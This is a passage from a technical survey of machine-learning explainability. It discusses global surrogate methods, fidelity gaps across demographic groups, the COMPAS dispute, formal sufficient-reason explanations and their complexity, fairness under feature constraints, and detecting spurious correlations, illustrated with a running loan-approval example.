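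| Neural network, COMPAS data | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.789 (1,014) | 0.627 (1,515) |
| Random forest, COMPAS data | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 (1,515) |
| Random forest, Italian tax fraud | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 (2,013) |

GLocalX uses far fewer rules than the trees, usually with slightly lower fidelity. Using all the local rules together gave the lowest fidelity on every row, probably because a rule that fits one case often also applies to others that it gets wrong. On the COMPAS data, three rules disagree with the neural network on almost a quarter of defendants, and the rules don't show which ones.

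### Selecting a few local models

In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) select a few local explanations from a large collection without changing them. They had noticed that a local model fitted to one case often describes its neighbours about equally well, which makes most of the collection redundant. The method works with any local explanation that can make predictions, such as LIME's linear models.

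1. Generate a few hundred local models.
2. Run every local model on every case and record its loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from the original's.
3. Choose a small number k of models, starting with none and repeatedly adding whichever improves the selection most. The criterion can be coverage (the share of cases for which at least one chosen model has a loss below a set tolerance), the average loss when each case uses its best model, or a mixture of the two.
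4. Assign each case to the chosen model with the lowest loss on it. A new case gets the model assigned to the nearest known case.

As with submodular pick, the selection in step 3 always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage or reduction in loss.

For the lender's score, suppose the local models are 0.4 + 0.5·I near urban applicants and 0.4 + 0.5·I − 0.4·A near rural ones. The urban model is right for everyone except rural women, so it covers 95% of applicants and the method chooses it first. The rural model covers the remaining 5%, so a user learns that sex matters only by asking for at least two models.

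Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets and several kinds of local explanation. On the datasets they present in detail, about five models matched and sometimes outperformed the full set of 500 on new cases. Their "fidelity" measure is the average loss, so lower values are better. The results depended little on the tolerance. In one example, four models summarised 500 explanations of a classifier of particle collisions, and their coefficients agreed with physical theory.

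On the census data, a single linear model for all cases had a lower loss on new cases than even the full set of local models, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of the known cases. Local models fit the cases they came from, but a new case is given the local model of its nearest neighbour, which may not fit it.

Coverage on known cases also overstates how good the explanation is, because step 4 uses the original's output to pick a model. The loan model has only four different scores, so four models that always return 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 would cover every applicant with zero loss. These models use no features, so everything a reader wants to know would be in the list that assigns applicants to models, and that list gives no rule for the assignment. Gradient explanations of a decision tree are constants of this kind. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method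 does not account for where in the data each chosen model applies.

### Saying where each simple model applies

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) makes the regions part of the surrogate. It spreads points evenly over the whole range of the inputs, queries the original at each point, and fits a linear model. Where the fit is poor, it splits the range into two boxes along one feature and fits a linear model in each. It repeats this until the linear models explain 95% of the variance in their boxes or a box has too few points. The coefficients in an applicant's box serve as her local explanation, and the box's boundaries show where that explanation applies.

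GLEAMS computes a feature's global score by averaging the absolute values of its coefficients over the boxes, weighting each box by its volume instead of by the number of people in it. It accepts only continuous features, but the loan model can illustrate the formula. Urban and rural addresses each take up half of the input space, and the coefficient of sex is 0 in one half and −0.4 in the other, so the score for sex is 0.2. Weighting by applicants would give 0.04. Weighting by volume keeps small groups from disappearing in the average, but it also counts boxes that contain nobody.

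With more features, boxes become harder to fill with points. Within each box, Visani and colleagues measured the rank correlation between GLEAMS's ordering of features and the features' measured effect on the prediction. For a neural network trained on wine data, the correlation was 0.77, against 0.51 for LIME and 0.53 for SHAP. On two datasets with more features, it was −0.19 and 0.01, and LIME and SHAP both did better. Visani and colleagues think more points would help.

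MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues presented in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), lets the user choose the features that define the regions. Its surrogate has two levels of rules. Outer conditions divide the population into groups, and inner rules describe the original's decisions within each group. An optimisation program picks rules that agree with the original, overlap little and are few and short. A user who asks for groups defined by address could get this description of the lender:

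- If the address is urban: approve if income is high, otherwise reject.
- If the address is rural: approve if income is high and the applicant is a man, otherwise reject.

A user who asks MUSE for groups defined by sex could get a rule for men that depends on income alone and a rule for women that also depends on address. Both descriptions are exact. But if the user names no feature and the size limit is tight, MUSE may well return the single rule based on income. MUSE is therefore useful for answering "for whom?" when the user already suspects which groups to look at.

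### Fidelity for different groups

The loan rule imitates the model perfectly for men and less well for women. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, without using protected group membership as an input. They fitted two kinds of surrogate, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The table shows results for the neural networks, in percentage points of fidelity.

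| Data and protected attribute | Surrogate | Worst group, below the overall average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | Tree | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, race | GAM | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Passing the bar exam, race | Tree | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, sex | Tree | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, race | Tree | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were large mainly for the bar exam, the only dataset with five groups instead of two. LIME's local models had larger gaps on some data, with one group 21.4 points below the average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

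Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that these gaps can distort a fairness audit. The difference between two groups' approval rates changes from the original to the surrogate by exactly the gap between the groups in the surrogate's mean error, where approving someone the original rejects counts as +1 and rejecting someone it approves counts as −1. The lender approves 50% of men and 45% of women. The surrogate approves 50% of each, because it wrongly approves 5% of women and no men. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would find no disparity.

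They tried to close the gaps by repeating cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size in the surrogate's training data. This did not reliably help, and in one case it made the gap much larger. It would change nothing in the loan data, where men and women are already equally common. Making all four combinations of sex and address equally common would raise the error from ignoring rural women from 2.5% to 12.5% of cases, but only someone who suspected that combination would think to do this. Making the original model fairer worked better. For the bar exam, it cut the mean gap for trees from 7.4 points to 0.8, but made the model less accurate.

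### Does the imitation use the same features? The COMPAS dispute

Even a surrogate with high fidelity for every group may use different features from the original. In 2016, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. Among people in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. ProPublica also used a logistic regression, in effect a surrogate for the secret COMPAS model, to predict whether a defendant got a higher score. Race made a difference to the prediction even after the regression accounted for age, sex and criminal history.

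Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reply that an imitation like this does not show which features COMPAS uses. One reason they give is that the public data lack some of its 137 variables, most of which come from a questionnaire. All 12 items on education and work are missing, as are all 10 on substance abuse. A surrogate fitted without these items attributes their influence to measured features that correlate with them. Similarly, if an outsider's data include sex but not working hours, the best imitation of the lender who penalises part-time work is "reject women, approve men". This rule agrees with the lender on 90% of applicants, although the lender's model does not use sex as an input.

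The company's documentation describes the scores as linear in age. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record and the least risky answers. These scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but they fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year from then to age 50, and 0.021 per year after that.

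When a score follows such a curve, a regression that assumes a straight line can wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race. Suppose the score depends only on age, following this curve, and a sample contains white defendants aged 40 and 60 and Black defendants aged 20. The white defendants score −2.24 and −2.80. A line through these points predicts −1.69 at age 20, but the actual score is −1.30, so the regression attributes the difference of 0.39 to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve and concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

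In ProPublica's defence, its published regression sorted defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45) instead of fitting a straight line to age. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since on Rudin and colleagues' curve a 25-year-old still scores 0.82 more than a 45-year-old in the same group. Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction also rests on assumptions about questionnaire answers they do not have, and they say that outsiders cannot verify it. They show that the data are compatible with a score that ignores race, but not that the score does ignore race.

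The regression also shows whether Black and white defendants with similar records received different scores, regardless of which inputs the program used. A difference caused by proxies would still matter to the defendants. Rudin and colleagues themselves point out that COMPAS asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which they regard as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

ProPublica's comparison of error rates needs no surrogate, so the objection to imitations does not apply to it. A different objection is that fairness has several incompatible definitions. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by the definition ProPublica chose. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) goes further and states that other researchers did not validate ProPublica's findings, citing Rudin and colleagues' reply among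 its evidence. Both sides had to guess at the COMPAS formula because the company kept it secret. Rudin and colleagues mainly conclude that courts should use transparent models, which they say predict just as well.

A surrogate that leaves out race doesn't settle whether the original model uses it, either. For a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, GLocalX produced six rules with a fidelity of 0.86. The rules use age, sex, prior offences, the charge and time in prison, but not race. Yet 70% of the defendants covered by the rules that predict reoffending were African-American, compared with 50% of those covered by the other rules. Setzu and colleagues misread these figures as the rates at which African-Americans and Caucasians count as reoffenders. The figures do not show whether the forest uses race, because the two sets of defendants also differ in their criminal records. Unlike the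 critics of COMPAS, Setzu and colleagues had the model itself, so they could have tested this by changing each defendant's recorded race and comparing the forest's outputs.

### Why a much simpler model must differ somewhere

A surrogate that is significantly simpler than the original model must differ from it on at least one input, however well the surrogate is chosen. Rao (2025) proves this as the complexity gap theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, which treats an explanation as a function that returns an output for every input. The paper measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

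In this theorem, a model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same decisions, not the size of the model's file. A forest of a thousand trees might make exactly the same decisions as the lender's one-line rule, "approve if income is high, except for rural women". Its complexity would then be at most that of the rule, and the rule would explain it perfectly. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so there is no general way to calculate whether a large model has such a short equivalent.

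Rao also shows how long a description may have to be when all we know about a model is that its output changes gradually. One can divide the input space into small cells and store one output for each. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the slope is at most 1 and the description may be wrong by at most 0.1, this takes 729 cells for three features and about 1.1 trillion for ten. A model with more structure needs a much shorter description. For example, if the output is a sum of ten terms, one per feature, ten curves describe it.

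The theorem proves that a simpler model disagrees with the original on at least one input, but it doesn't identify which. Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, the largest over all possible inputs, from the expected error, the average over inputs as they occur in practice. For the rule on income, the worst case is a completely wrong decision, while the expected error is 2.5%. A simpler model can have an expected error of zero. If a credit model behaves oddly only for impossible applicants, such as 19-year-olds with thirty years in the same job, a surrogate without this behavior matches the original for every real applicant.

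Whether a surrogate's errors on rare inputs matter depends on the question. Ignoring 2.5% of applicants matters little to a manager who wants to know what mostly drives approvals, but it leaves an auditor who asks about sex discrimination without an answer. Rare inputs can also become common once people have a reason to submit them. If a model approved every application with a stated income of exactly 41,237 euros, a surrogate without that rule would match nearly all past decisions, but it would match fewer new ones once fraudsters discovered the rule and used it.

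Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This holds for worst-case error, where a single disagreement between the explanation and the model is enough to make the error non-negligible. Rao proposes avoiding this problem by having regulators state, for each purpose, which inputs matter and how much error is acceptable on them. In an audit of sex discrimination, the relevant inputs would be pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, and the surrogate would have to reproduce the difference between the model's outputs for each pair. The income rule fails this test for high-income rural applicants, despite its high overall fidelity.

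Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to systems such as chatbots that produce varying outputs with certain probabilities. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute those probabilities from it to any precision. They prove that for any input x and output y, up to a constant and a small logarithmic term,

length of the explanation + surprise at y ≥ complexity of y given x

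All three quantities are in bits. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to y, so it is small if the system predicts good outputs well. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The inequality holds because the explanation yields the probabilities, which let us encode y in about as many bits as its surprise. The explanation and this code together describe y, so their total length can't be much less than the complexity.

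If good answers are complex and the system predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation must be long, and Suzuki and Wang argue that people cannot understand an explanation that is too long. They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. But the inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, which means about a page for a page of text and almost nothing for a lender's yes or no. The result therefore places no real limit on explanations of classifiers. It also covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful ones, which include every surrogate in this section, to future work.

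## Exact answers from logic, and how hard they are to compute

Someone who has the model itself, not just its outputs, can sometimes prove what it does on every input. Formal explainability research treats a decision as a logical function of the features and derives explanations from that function without sampling. Most of its results concern yes-or-no features and two possible decisions, so they apply directly to the lender, which approves applicants who have high income and are not rural women.

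For example, low income is a sufficient reason for a rejection, because the model rejects a low-income applicant whatever their sex and address. A sufficient reason is minimal if leaving out any one feature makes it insufficient. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to reverse the decision while the others stay fixed. The table lists the minimal reasons of both kinds for every applicant.

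| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, anyone but a rural woman | reject | low income | income |
| Low income, rural woman | reject | low income; woman and rural | income and sex; income and address |
| High income, rural woman | reject | woman and rural | sex; address |
| High income, urban woman | approve | high income and urban | income; address |
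| High income, rural man | approve | high income and man | income; sex |
| High income, urban man | approve | high income and urban; high income and man | income; sex and address |

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. In the lender example, no two features are enough. Income and address, for instance, do not settle the decision for high-income rural applicants. The only global sufficient reason is therefore the set of all three features, even though income alone settles the decision for half of the applicants.

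### How local reasons determine the global one

Bassan and colleagues prove that the global sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Suppose a set S shares no feature with one of an applicant's contrastive reasons. Changing the features in that reason can reverse the decision about her without changing any feature in S, so S doesn't settle the decision. Conversely, if S doesn't settle the decision for some applicant, another applicant has the same values for S but gets a different decision. The features on which the two differ form a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S. In the table, income, sex and address are each a contrastive reason by themselves for some applicant, so a global sufficient reason must contain all three.

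A model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which is the set of features it uses. A global sufficient reason must contain every feature that can reverse the decision on its own for some input. It needs no others, because if two inputs get different decisions, turning one into the other by changing a single feature at a time must switch the decision at some step, and the feature changed at that step reverses the decision on its own.

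Bassan and colleagues also state this result feature by feature. A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason for the decision contains it. This is the case exactly when changing that feature alone can reverse the decision. A feature is globally redundant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason for any input. Every feature is either necessary for at least one input or globally redundant. No feature is necessary for the rejection of a low-income rural woman, because her two sufficient reasons share no features, but each of the three features is necessary for someone else's decision.

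There can be far more local sufficient reasons than global ones. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 30, any 15 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so this one decision has about 155 million such reasons. The only global sufficient reason is the full list of 30.

The minimal set of features is unique if every combination of feature values is a possible input, but otherwise there can be several. If the lender's table records sex in two columns that always agree, then income, address and either one of those columns determine the decision for every real applicant, so there are two minimal sets.

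### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a question by how the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the input, which here is the model. A method runs in polynomial time if this time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. Whether a model never uses a feature is a coNP question, because two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions prove that the answer is "no". The hardest questions in NP and coNP are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, respectively. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.

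Bassan and colleagues classified several questions by how hard they are to answer for decision trees, perceptrons and neural networks with yes-or-no features. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. In the table, "beyond NP" marks questions that would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question in one step.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
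|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model never use this feature? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is the feature in no minimal sufficient reason for this one decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | beyond NP |
| Do some k features settle every decision? | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features settle this one decision? | NP-complete | polynomial | beyond NP |
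| Is the feature necessary for every decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is the feature necessary for this one decision? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

Comparing the leaves of a decision tree in pairs can prove that the model never uses sex. The model uses sex exactly when two leaves have different labels and the conditions on their paths contradict each other only on sex. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Unlike a search for the word "sex" in the tree, this test ignores splits on sex that never change a label.

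For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest set of features that settles every decision is easier than finding the smallest set that settles a single decision. Because the global set is unique, one can start with all the features and try to drop each of them once, in any order. For a neural network, each attempt takes one call to a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks. For a single decision, the order matters. With the low-income rural woman, trying to drop income first leaves sex and address, while trying address first leaves only income. Finding the smallest set for a single decision may therefore require a search through exponentially many candidates.

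Bassan and colleagues conclude that trees and neural networks are more interpretable globally than locally in this respect, and that the reverse is true of perceptrons. They are comparing computing times, and the answer that is easier to compute may tell a reader less. A large network usually uses nearly all of its inputs, so the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision is close to the full list.

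### Perceptrons with yes-or-no features

A perceptron is harder to check than a tree, even though one can read its weights, because a feature can have a non-zero weight and still never change a decision. Suppose a lender awards 4, 7, 12 and 20 points for four yes-or-no features, adds half a point for men, and approves anyone with at least 23.25 points. Sex changes the decision only for applicants with exactly 23 points from the other features, which is possible because 4 + 7 + 12 = 23. If the threshold were 22.25, sex would matter only at exactly 22 points. No combination of the four numbers adds up to 22, so sex would never change a decision, even though it is in the formula.

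Bassan and colleagues base their proof on subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. With 60 features there are about a billion billion combinations. However, the hard cases require weights with many digits. If the 60 weights are whole numbers up to 100, no total exceeds 6,000, and a program can find every possible total in a fraction of a second. The worst-case result therefore shouldn't stop anyone from auditing an ordinary points-based credit score.

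With real-valued features, it is easy to compute whether a perceptron uses a given feature. If the feature can take any value and its weight is not zero, moving it far enough up or down pushes the total across the threshold, so the model uses it. If every feature has a limited range, the totals that the other features can produce fill an interval, and it is enough to check whether the threshold is close enough to that interval for the feature to push the total across it. Bassan and colleagues write in an appendix that their hardness results for perceptrons extend to continuous inputs, but that can't be right for this question. The question does remain hard for neural networks, because they can combine continuous inputs in ways that imitate logical formulas.

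### Languages for asking questions

So far, each question has needed its own algorithm. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, propose a language called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), in which the user states a question and the software works out how to answer it. FOIL has two basic statements. One is that the model classifies a fully described input as positive, and the other is that one description keeps every value given in another and may fill in some of its blanks. Users combine these with "and", "not", "there is" and "for all".

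For example, FOIL can be used to check whether a bank's model would give a loan to anyone who is married and has no children, or whether the model is biased, meaning that it makes different decisions for two people who differ only in protected features. The loan model is biased in this sense because of its decisions for high-income rural applicants. FOIL can't count inputs, so it can be used to establish that biased decisions exist but not how many there are. It also can't express SHAP values.

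On decision trees, queries that use only "there is" or only "for all" can be answered in polynomial time. Queries that mix the two can be hard even if they are short. For example, given a partial description of an applicant, it is NP-hard to decide whether the missing features can be filled in so that the tree approves the applicant and would still approve them after a change to any single feature. In the loan model, no such applicant exists, because any approved applicant would be rejected if their income were changed to low.

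Arenas, Baez and colleagues tested the fast kind of query on 24 trees with 10 to 350 features and 100 to 1,000 leaves. None of 60 random queries took more than 2.5 seconds on a modest personal computer. For numerical features, their software splits the range at every threshold in the tree or the query. For example, a tree that tests only whether someone is over 16 and whether they are over 24 treats ages 17 and 19 the same. A query about people up to 18 includes one age but not the other, so the software adds 18 as a threshold.

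*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that no FOIL query can define the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, even on trees, because a fixed query can't reliably distinguish two large sets of features whose sizes differ by one. It also shows that some FOIL queries on trees are far beyond NP. The paper's new language, also called ExplAIner, adds a comparison of how many features two descriptions specify and limits how a query may combine "there is" and "for all". As a result, any given query can be answered on a tree with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers are often fast in practice, although the problem is NP-complete.

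### Fair decisions that reveal a biased model

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses sufficient reasons to study bias. It defines a decision as biased if the decision would change when only protected features change, and a classifier as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives two rules for identifying bias from a decision's minimal sufficient reasons. If all of these reasons contain a protected feature, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is not biased, but the classifier is.

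In Darwiche and Hirth's example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one other condition: a previous application, good grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan is a first-time applicant from a rich hometown who passed the exam and has good grades but no work experience. Her two minimal sufficient reasons for admission are the exam plus her grades and the exam plus her hometown. Her admission isn't biased, since she would get in without the rich hometown. But the second reason proves that the college's decision depends on hometown for some applicants.

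Passing the exam is not sufficient by itself, so the college would reject some applicant who passed it. That applicant can't come from a rich hometown, because passing the exam and coming from a rich hometown together guarantee admission. If only the hometown changed, the college would admit them. So a single minimal sufficient reason that contains a protected feature proves that the model uses that feature.

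In the loan model, a high-income urban man could learn that the lender discriminates from the reasons for his approval, since one of them is "high income and man". The reasons for rejecting a low-income rural woman also show this, although the lender would have rejected her even if she were a man. But software that returns only one reason might give her "low income", which doesn't mention sex. An auditor who checks for discrimination this way needs all the reasons for a decision, and there can be exponentially many.

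Darwiche and Hirth therefore combine the individual reasons into one formula, the complete reason. For the high-income urban man it is "high income, and either urban or a man". *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the complete reason can be compact even when the individual reasons are too many to list. If the classifier is a suitable logical circuit, an algorithm can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size. Researchers have translated some neural networks and probabilistic classifiers into such circuits, but the translation can be the slow step, because the circuit can be much larger than the original model.

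### Reasons that hold with high probability

A global sufficient reason must settle every decision, which often forces it to include almost every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax this requirement. They look for a minimal set of features such that two random inputs that agree on those features get the same decision with probability at least δ. Koriche and Bounia's sufficiency queries measure the same probability, which the table gives for the loan model.

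| Features on which two applicants agree | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.501 |
| Sex and address | 0.525 |
| Income | 0.953 |
| Income and sex | 0.955 |
| Income and address | 0.975 |
| All three | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, income alone is enough, and the explanation no longer includes sex. The average is high because the exceptions are rare, which is also why the one-line income rule has high fidelity.

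In return, global sets are much easier to compute. Adding a feature to a global set never lowers the probability, whereas for a single decision it can. For example, a random applicant shares a high-income rural woman's rejection with a probability of 52.5%, but a random high-income applicant does so with a probability of only 5%. One can therefore find a global set by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time while the probability stays above δ. When no single feature can be removed, no group of them can be removed either. This doesn't hold for a single decision, because removing two features together might keep the probability above δ even when removing either one alone would not.

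Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that when the population is a fixed dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model whose outputs are quick to compute, including neural networks. In the same setting, finding a minimal set for a single decision is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. But a model's minimal set is no longer unique. There can be exponentially many, so two analysts may list different features and both be right.

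Using a fixed dataset as the population also has a serious drawback. If no two applicants in the table have the same income, fixing an applicant's income leaves only her own row, so income determines every decision with probability 1, whatever the model does. Koriche and Bounia make a related objection, that a dataset with many features covers a negligible part of the possible inputs.

They also ask a different question. Instead of a minimal set that reaches a required probability, they look for the set of at most k features with the highest probability. Their method assumes independent features with a limited number of values and draws as many inputs as it needs. Write approval as +1 and rejection as −1, and let f_K be the average decision among inputs with the same values for the features in K. Then

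probability of the same decision = ½ · (1 + average of f_K²)

For income, f_K is −1 for low incomes and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for high ones. The average of the squares is 0.905, which gives the 0.9525 in the table. To avoid repeating this for every set K, Koriche and Bounia split the model's decision into a sum of terms, each involving a particular group of features. The average of f_K² is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms whose features all belong to K. Their algorithm finds the large coefficients by querying the model, then picks the set of at most k features with the largest sum. With high probability, the result is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible.

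The alternative is a greedy search that adds the most helpful feature at each step. It fails if features matter only in combination. For example, if a model approves applicants whenever two coin flips differ, neither flip helps alone, so the search never starts. Koriche and Bounia built a harder case with a distracting feature that helps a little by itself. Their method found the right set in all 40 runs, while the greedy search got stuck at 25% error in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features.

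On real data, the new method's sets were only slightly better than the greedy search's. The experiments used neural networks trained on nine datasets, each with 8 to 20 features reduced to yes-or-no values. The new method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but the greedy sets were never more than 0.018 worse than the best. The greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets reported in detail. The formal guarantee in these tests was also weak, because ε was 0.35 and the error can't exceed 0.5 even without any features.

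For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the best three features were two tests of age and one of the number of prior offences. Two random defendants who agree on these get the same prediction 86% of the time. These features mostly drive the predictions, but an auditor would still have to find out what determines the predictions in the other cases.

### When features constrain each other

Most of these definitions treat every combination of feature values as possible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring the fact that some combinations are impossible can change whether a classifier is judged fair. In one example, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. The rule seems unfair because maternity leave, a protected feature, is part of the apparent reason for every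 admission. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the rule amounts to "not employed" and is fair.

The opposite can also happen. An adoption agency records whether a child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last feature is protected, since using it would discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. When all three people are the same race, the approval appears to rest on the two permitted features. But if any two of the matches hold, the third must too, so in every possible case the agency approves exactly when the parents are the same race.

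Cooper and Bousdira compare three definitions of a fair classifier:

- Changing only protected features never changes the decision, among inputs that can occur.
- Every decision has at least one explanation without protected features.
- No explanation of any decision contains a protected feature.

Here, an "explanation" is a minimal sufficient reason that takes the constraints into account. A reason doesn't count if another one covers the same people and more. If no constraint links protected features to the others, the three definitions are equivalent. Otherwise, each is stricter than the one before it.

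The first definition, the paired test, can fail badly. Suppose again that two yes-or-no inputs are equal for every woman and different for every man, and that a lender approves only men. No two possible applicants differ in sex alone, so the lender passes. The lender fails the second definition, because "man" covers every approved applicant, while any one combination of the two inputs' values covers only half of them. But if the table has a second column for sex that nobody has marked as protected, every decision has an explanation that uses the unmarked column, so the lender passes the second definition and fails only the third.

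The stricter definitions take more computation. Testing the first is coNP-complete and takes one call to a SAT solver, if the model and the constraints can be written as logical formulas, as researchers have done for random forests. Cooper and Bousdira give only upper bounds for the other two, in complexity classes further beyond NP, and acknowledge that this makes them difficult to apply. All three definitions also account only for constraints that hold without exception. If 90% of women and 10% of men work part-time, every combination of sex and working hours still occurs, so no such constraint links them, and a lender that penalises part-time work and ignores sex is fair by all three.

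### How large a model these methods can handle

For single decision trees, size is rarely a problem, as the tests of FOIL show. For ensembles of trees, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that divides the input space into regions and counts those where a small change to chosen features can alter a decision, rather than only checking whether any exist. The count shows how common the problem is among possible inputs, which may differ from how common it is among real people. Naik, Garg and colleagues report that XCount is much faster than other approaches and scales well as ensembles grow.

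For neural networks, the verifier limits which exact answers can be computed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes sufficient reasons for single predictions of medium-sized and large networks. It saves time by using bounds on the network's output to discard many irrelevant features at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports formal explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but these networks were specially trained to make it easier to prove that small input changes don't change their predictions. Its method also gives a weaker guarantee when the verifier can't decide whether a feature matters. Both papers explain one prediction at a time, and neither proves that a network of this size never uses a feature.

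*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks. It studies networks designed to be easier to analyse because they add up the outputs of small networks that each read only a few features. Even for these, finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is beyond NP if the small networks can combine features. In practice, the paper's method found much smaller reasons than a greedy search, and the networks that combine features were considerably more accurate than ones that keep every feature separate.

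## Finding features nobody thought to ask about

An auditor has to think of sex as a possible feature before testing whether the loan model uses it. This hardly limits the audit, because the auditor could run the paired test on each of the model's three columns. The same approach works for a table with three hundred columns, but not for images. An X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 features, and a classifier may rely on something other than an individual pixel, such as a hospital's label in the corner or the sharpness of the background.

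A global summary describes a model only in terms of the features or concepts that someone supplied, so confirming a suspected feature is a different task from discovering an unsuspected one. Pixel scores show where in an image the model found evidence, but not which property of that area mattered. Concept scores cover only the concepts that someone chose to test.

The list of possible shortcuts is also very long, especially for rare classes. Suppose a class has n training images, and an irrelevant yes-or-no property is "yes" in half of all images. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that all n images share the same value with probability 2^(1−n), which is one in 512 for ten images. Out of 10,000 such properties, about 20 would be the same throughout a ten-image class by chance.

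Even research on discovering features often starts from a named attribute. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps the image regions behind a vision model's shortcuts, but it uses sensitive attributes known in advance.

### A test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a signal that the user does not know about in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, and the breed of a dog. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In one version, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

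To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to the signal's class. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as reliant on the signal. Normal models had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

They then compared heat maps from reliant and normal models, using an index of visual similarity. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

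- Known signal: how closely the reliant model's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- Unknown signal: how closely the reliant model's map of an image without the signal matches the normal model's map. High values are bad, because a user who has no image with the signal would notice nothing odd.
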